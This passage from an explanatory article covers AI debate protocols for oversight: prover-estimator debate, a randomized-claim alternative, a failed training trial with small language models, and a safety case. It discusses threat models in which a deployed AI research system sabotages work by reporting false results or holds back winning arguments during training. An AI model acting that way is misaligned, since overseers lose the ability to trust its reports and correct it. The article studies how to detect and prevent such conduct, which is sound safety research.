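4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true. Alice gains points if this differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
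5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim. At the end, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true, and Alice scores against Bob's figure for it.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether a program with 100 functions works. Both have seen it crash and know that exactly one function is faulty, but neither knows which. Alice claims the program works. If Bob had to name the faulty function, he would have a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

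In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say that the program fails and that the fault is equally likely to be in any function. Each function then has a 99% chance of working. If Alice picks one and says that 99% is too low, the judge tests it. She gains 0.01 if the function works, which happens 99 times out of 100, and loses 0.99 if it doesn't, so her average gain is zero. She can't do better by choosing another function or saying that 99% is too high, because she knows no more than Bob about where the fault is. If she had admitted that the program fails, she would have received the opening reward.

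Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of functions because separate probabilities for each function could contradict his first answer. If each function independently had a 99% chance of working, there would be a 37% chance that they all did. Alice could then gain points by saying that his original estimate of zero was too low.

### Arguments that are too sensitive

Bob can also use the same estimates to defeat a correct argument. Suppose all 100 functions work, but Bob still says that one is faulty. Alice can point out that his figure for any function is too low, but she gains only 0.01 because it is one percentage point off.

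Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

| Argument | Fewest wrong subclaims that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All three pieces of evidence hold, and any two would be enough | 2 of 3 | 1.5 |
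| The total is right because both halves are right | 1 of 2 | 2 |
| More than half of 60 studies support the claim, because 40 do | 10 of 40 | 4 |
| More than half of 99 studies support the claim, because 50 do | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| The program works because all 100 functions work | 1 of 100 | 100 |

Suppose Alice correctly says that 40 of 60 studies show a benefit from caffeine. To deny that most studies do, Bob has to claim that at least 10 of those 40 don't. He therefore has to give at least one of the 40 a 75% chance or less of showing a benefit, and Alice can gain 0.25 by choosing that study.

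The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest Alice can recover whatever she lost to Bob's earlier lies. If the designer sets ρ to 4 and Alice splits her claim once, the opening reward is 1/16, or about 0.06. Bob could avoid losing this amount by denying her correct answer. In the debate about caffeine, he would lose 0.25 by denying it, so he does better by being honest. In the debate about the program, he would lose only 0.01, so he does better by lying.

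If the debate has *d* rounds of splitting and Alice has a stable argument whose subclaims she can all answer correctly, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, however capable Bob is. If she answers only 70% of questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that limits her to about 70% of this amount, plus a small margin. That limit applies even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, because correct arguments lose, but it doesn't give Alice a reason to lie.

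Bob may need much more computing power than Alice if there are many subclaims. With *q* subclaims in each step, the bound on his work includes a factor of *q*2<sup>3*q*</sup>. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims but more than ten billion for ten. Real debates would therefore have to split each claim into only a few parts, unlike the examples with 60 studies and 100 functions.

The proof also doesn't explain how to train Bob. The proof starts with equal probabilities and adjusts them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. The number of adjustments is limited, so a good strategy for Bob must exist. But each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find.

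The original theorem from June 2025 defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the first version, Barnes had already argued that the stability requirement excluded arguments in which every step has to be right, and that the protocol didn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. But Barnes also thought that honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and using debate for the rest.

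Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two must be similar models with access to the same knowledge. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to use arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Choosing a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument.

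1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims and says whether each one is true. She loses if her answers don't support her conclusion.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. If ρ is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.
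4. After *d* rounds, the judge checks the last claim. Alice wins if she is right about it.

The calculation gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ. With 40 favourable studies out of 60, any such set must include at least 10 of the 40. Each favourable study therefore gets a weight of 1/10, and the weights add up to 4.

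Bob then picks one of the 40 uniformly at random. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least 10 of them don't support it, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one that doesn't. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 studies are favourable, ρ is 50, and Bob can object, without reading any studies, that the argument is too sensitive.

Since each round keeps the debate on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, a wrong answer loses a *d*-round debate with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Suppose every claim rests on three pieces of evidence, any two of which would be enough, and the debate has ten rounds. The full argument contains 59,049 claims at the lowest level. One debate has at least a 1-in-58 chance of exposing a wrong answer, and 172 debates, each needing only one human judgment, have a 95% chance.

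This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also show that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it works whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate, because the judge will agree with her about any claim Bob chooses. An honest Bob only has to follow the calculation, without knowing which claim is false or how Alice tends to argue. In prover-estimator debate, his best estimates depend on her strategy.

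The result for Bob depends on repeating the debate. In a single ten-round debate, he might have only a 1 in 58 chance of exposing Alice by following the calculation. He could do better by going straight to the flaw if he knew where it was.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can work with far fewer judgments if it treats the judge as a black box that answers yes or no without revealing how it decides. For any such protocol, mistakes can be placed so that they overturn the conclusion but mostly avoid the claims the protocol tends to check. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the claims at the lowest level are different, a protocol that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 0.9ρ<sup>*d*</sup> judgments, which is 52 in the ten-round example. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see Alice's whole argument.

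The bound also explains why the forest debate is so hard. A total can be wrong because of a mistake in either half, so ρ is 2. After ten splits, ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is 1,024, the same as the number of plots. If Alice may be wrong about only one plot, the judge saves almost no work compared with checking them all. To do better, a protocol would have to use more knowledge about how the judge decides or about the structure of the problem.

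### A trial with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover broke the claim that a particular answer was correct into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which one to continue with. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge.

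Most of the training used two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. After every batch of debates, the estimator learned to match its probabilities to the judge's answers. The prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. Its rewards encouraged it to find subclaims the estimator had misjudged and to break down claims in ways that led to correct answers.

Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities fluctuated with no clear downward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had barely changed. Runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no steady improvement, although the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

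Guan and Hou report two kinds of degenerate strategy: exploiting the estimator and conveying no information. Their measurements fit the second much better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%. A prover that successfully exploited the estimator should have earned more reward.

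These results count against the training method, at least with models this small, but they don't contradict the equilibrium analysis. The theorems apply when Alice has a stable argument and Bob responds almost as well as possible to her strategy. The models met neither condition, and Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the framework. They also used short debates and did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol prevents it.

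Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not just a result of small models. This is hard to conclude from their experiment, since they also list model size, noisy judgments and incoherent subclaims among its limitations. Kenton and colleagues improved a much more capable model's answers by training it with ordinary debate. Still, Guan and Hou give a practical example of the gap between the best strategy and the one training produces. They suggest making the judge's answers more reliable and teaching the estimator to give accurate probabilities before training both models together.

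### What a safety case also needs

Even a debate protocol that worked well in training would provide only part of an argument that an AI system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketched such an argument, called a safety case, with prover-estimator debate in mind. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would have to show four things.

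1. Training has brought the system close to best play in the debate game.
2. A system close to best play gives wrong or dishonest answers only rarely.
3. The error rate won't rise too far once the company starts using the system.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

A sound protocol mainly supports the second claim, and only if human judgments are reliable enough. If people tended to believe any claim that sounded positive, Alice could word her subclaims to exploit this. When a commenter raised this problem in the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving called it a big issue that needed more work.

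The first claim could fail if a model held back winning arguments during training. To check for this, Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed, to see whether her reward falls. They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the system may have missed.

The company would support the third claim by continuing debate training while it used the system, so that the system could adapt to new kinds of questions. It would support the fourth by limiting what the system could do. One copy would answer researchers' questions but could not run code. Another would work in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, send back something like a research paper and then be reset. Neither would handle questions that depend on value judgments. These limits matter because a low average error rate would offer little protection if a single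 error could be catastrophic.

Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could yet make a strong safety case this way. The October 2026 protocol strengthens the theoretical support for the second claim. Li and colleagues also expect dominant strategies to be easier to train, which would help with the first claim, but they have not tested this.
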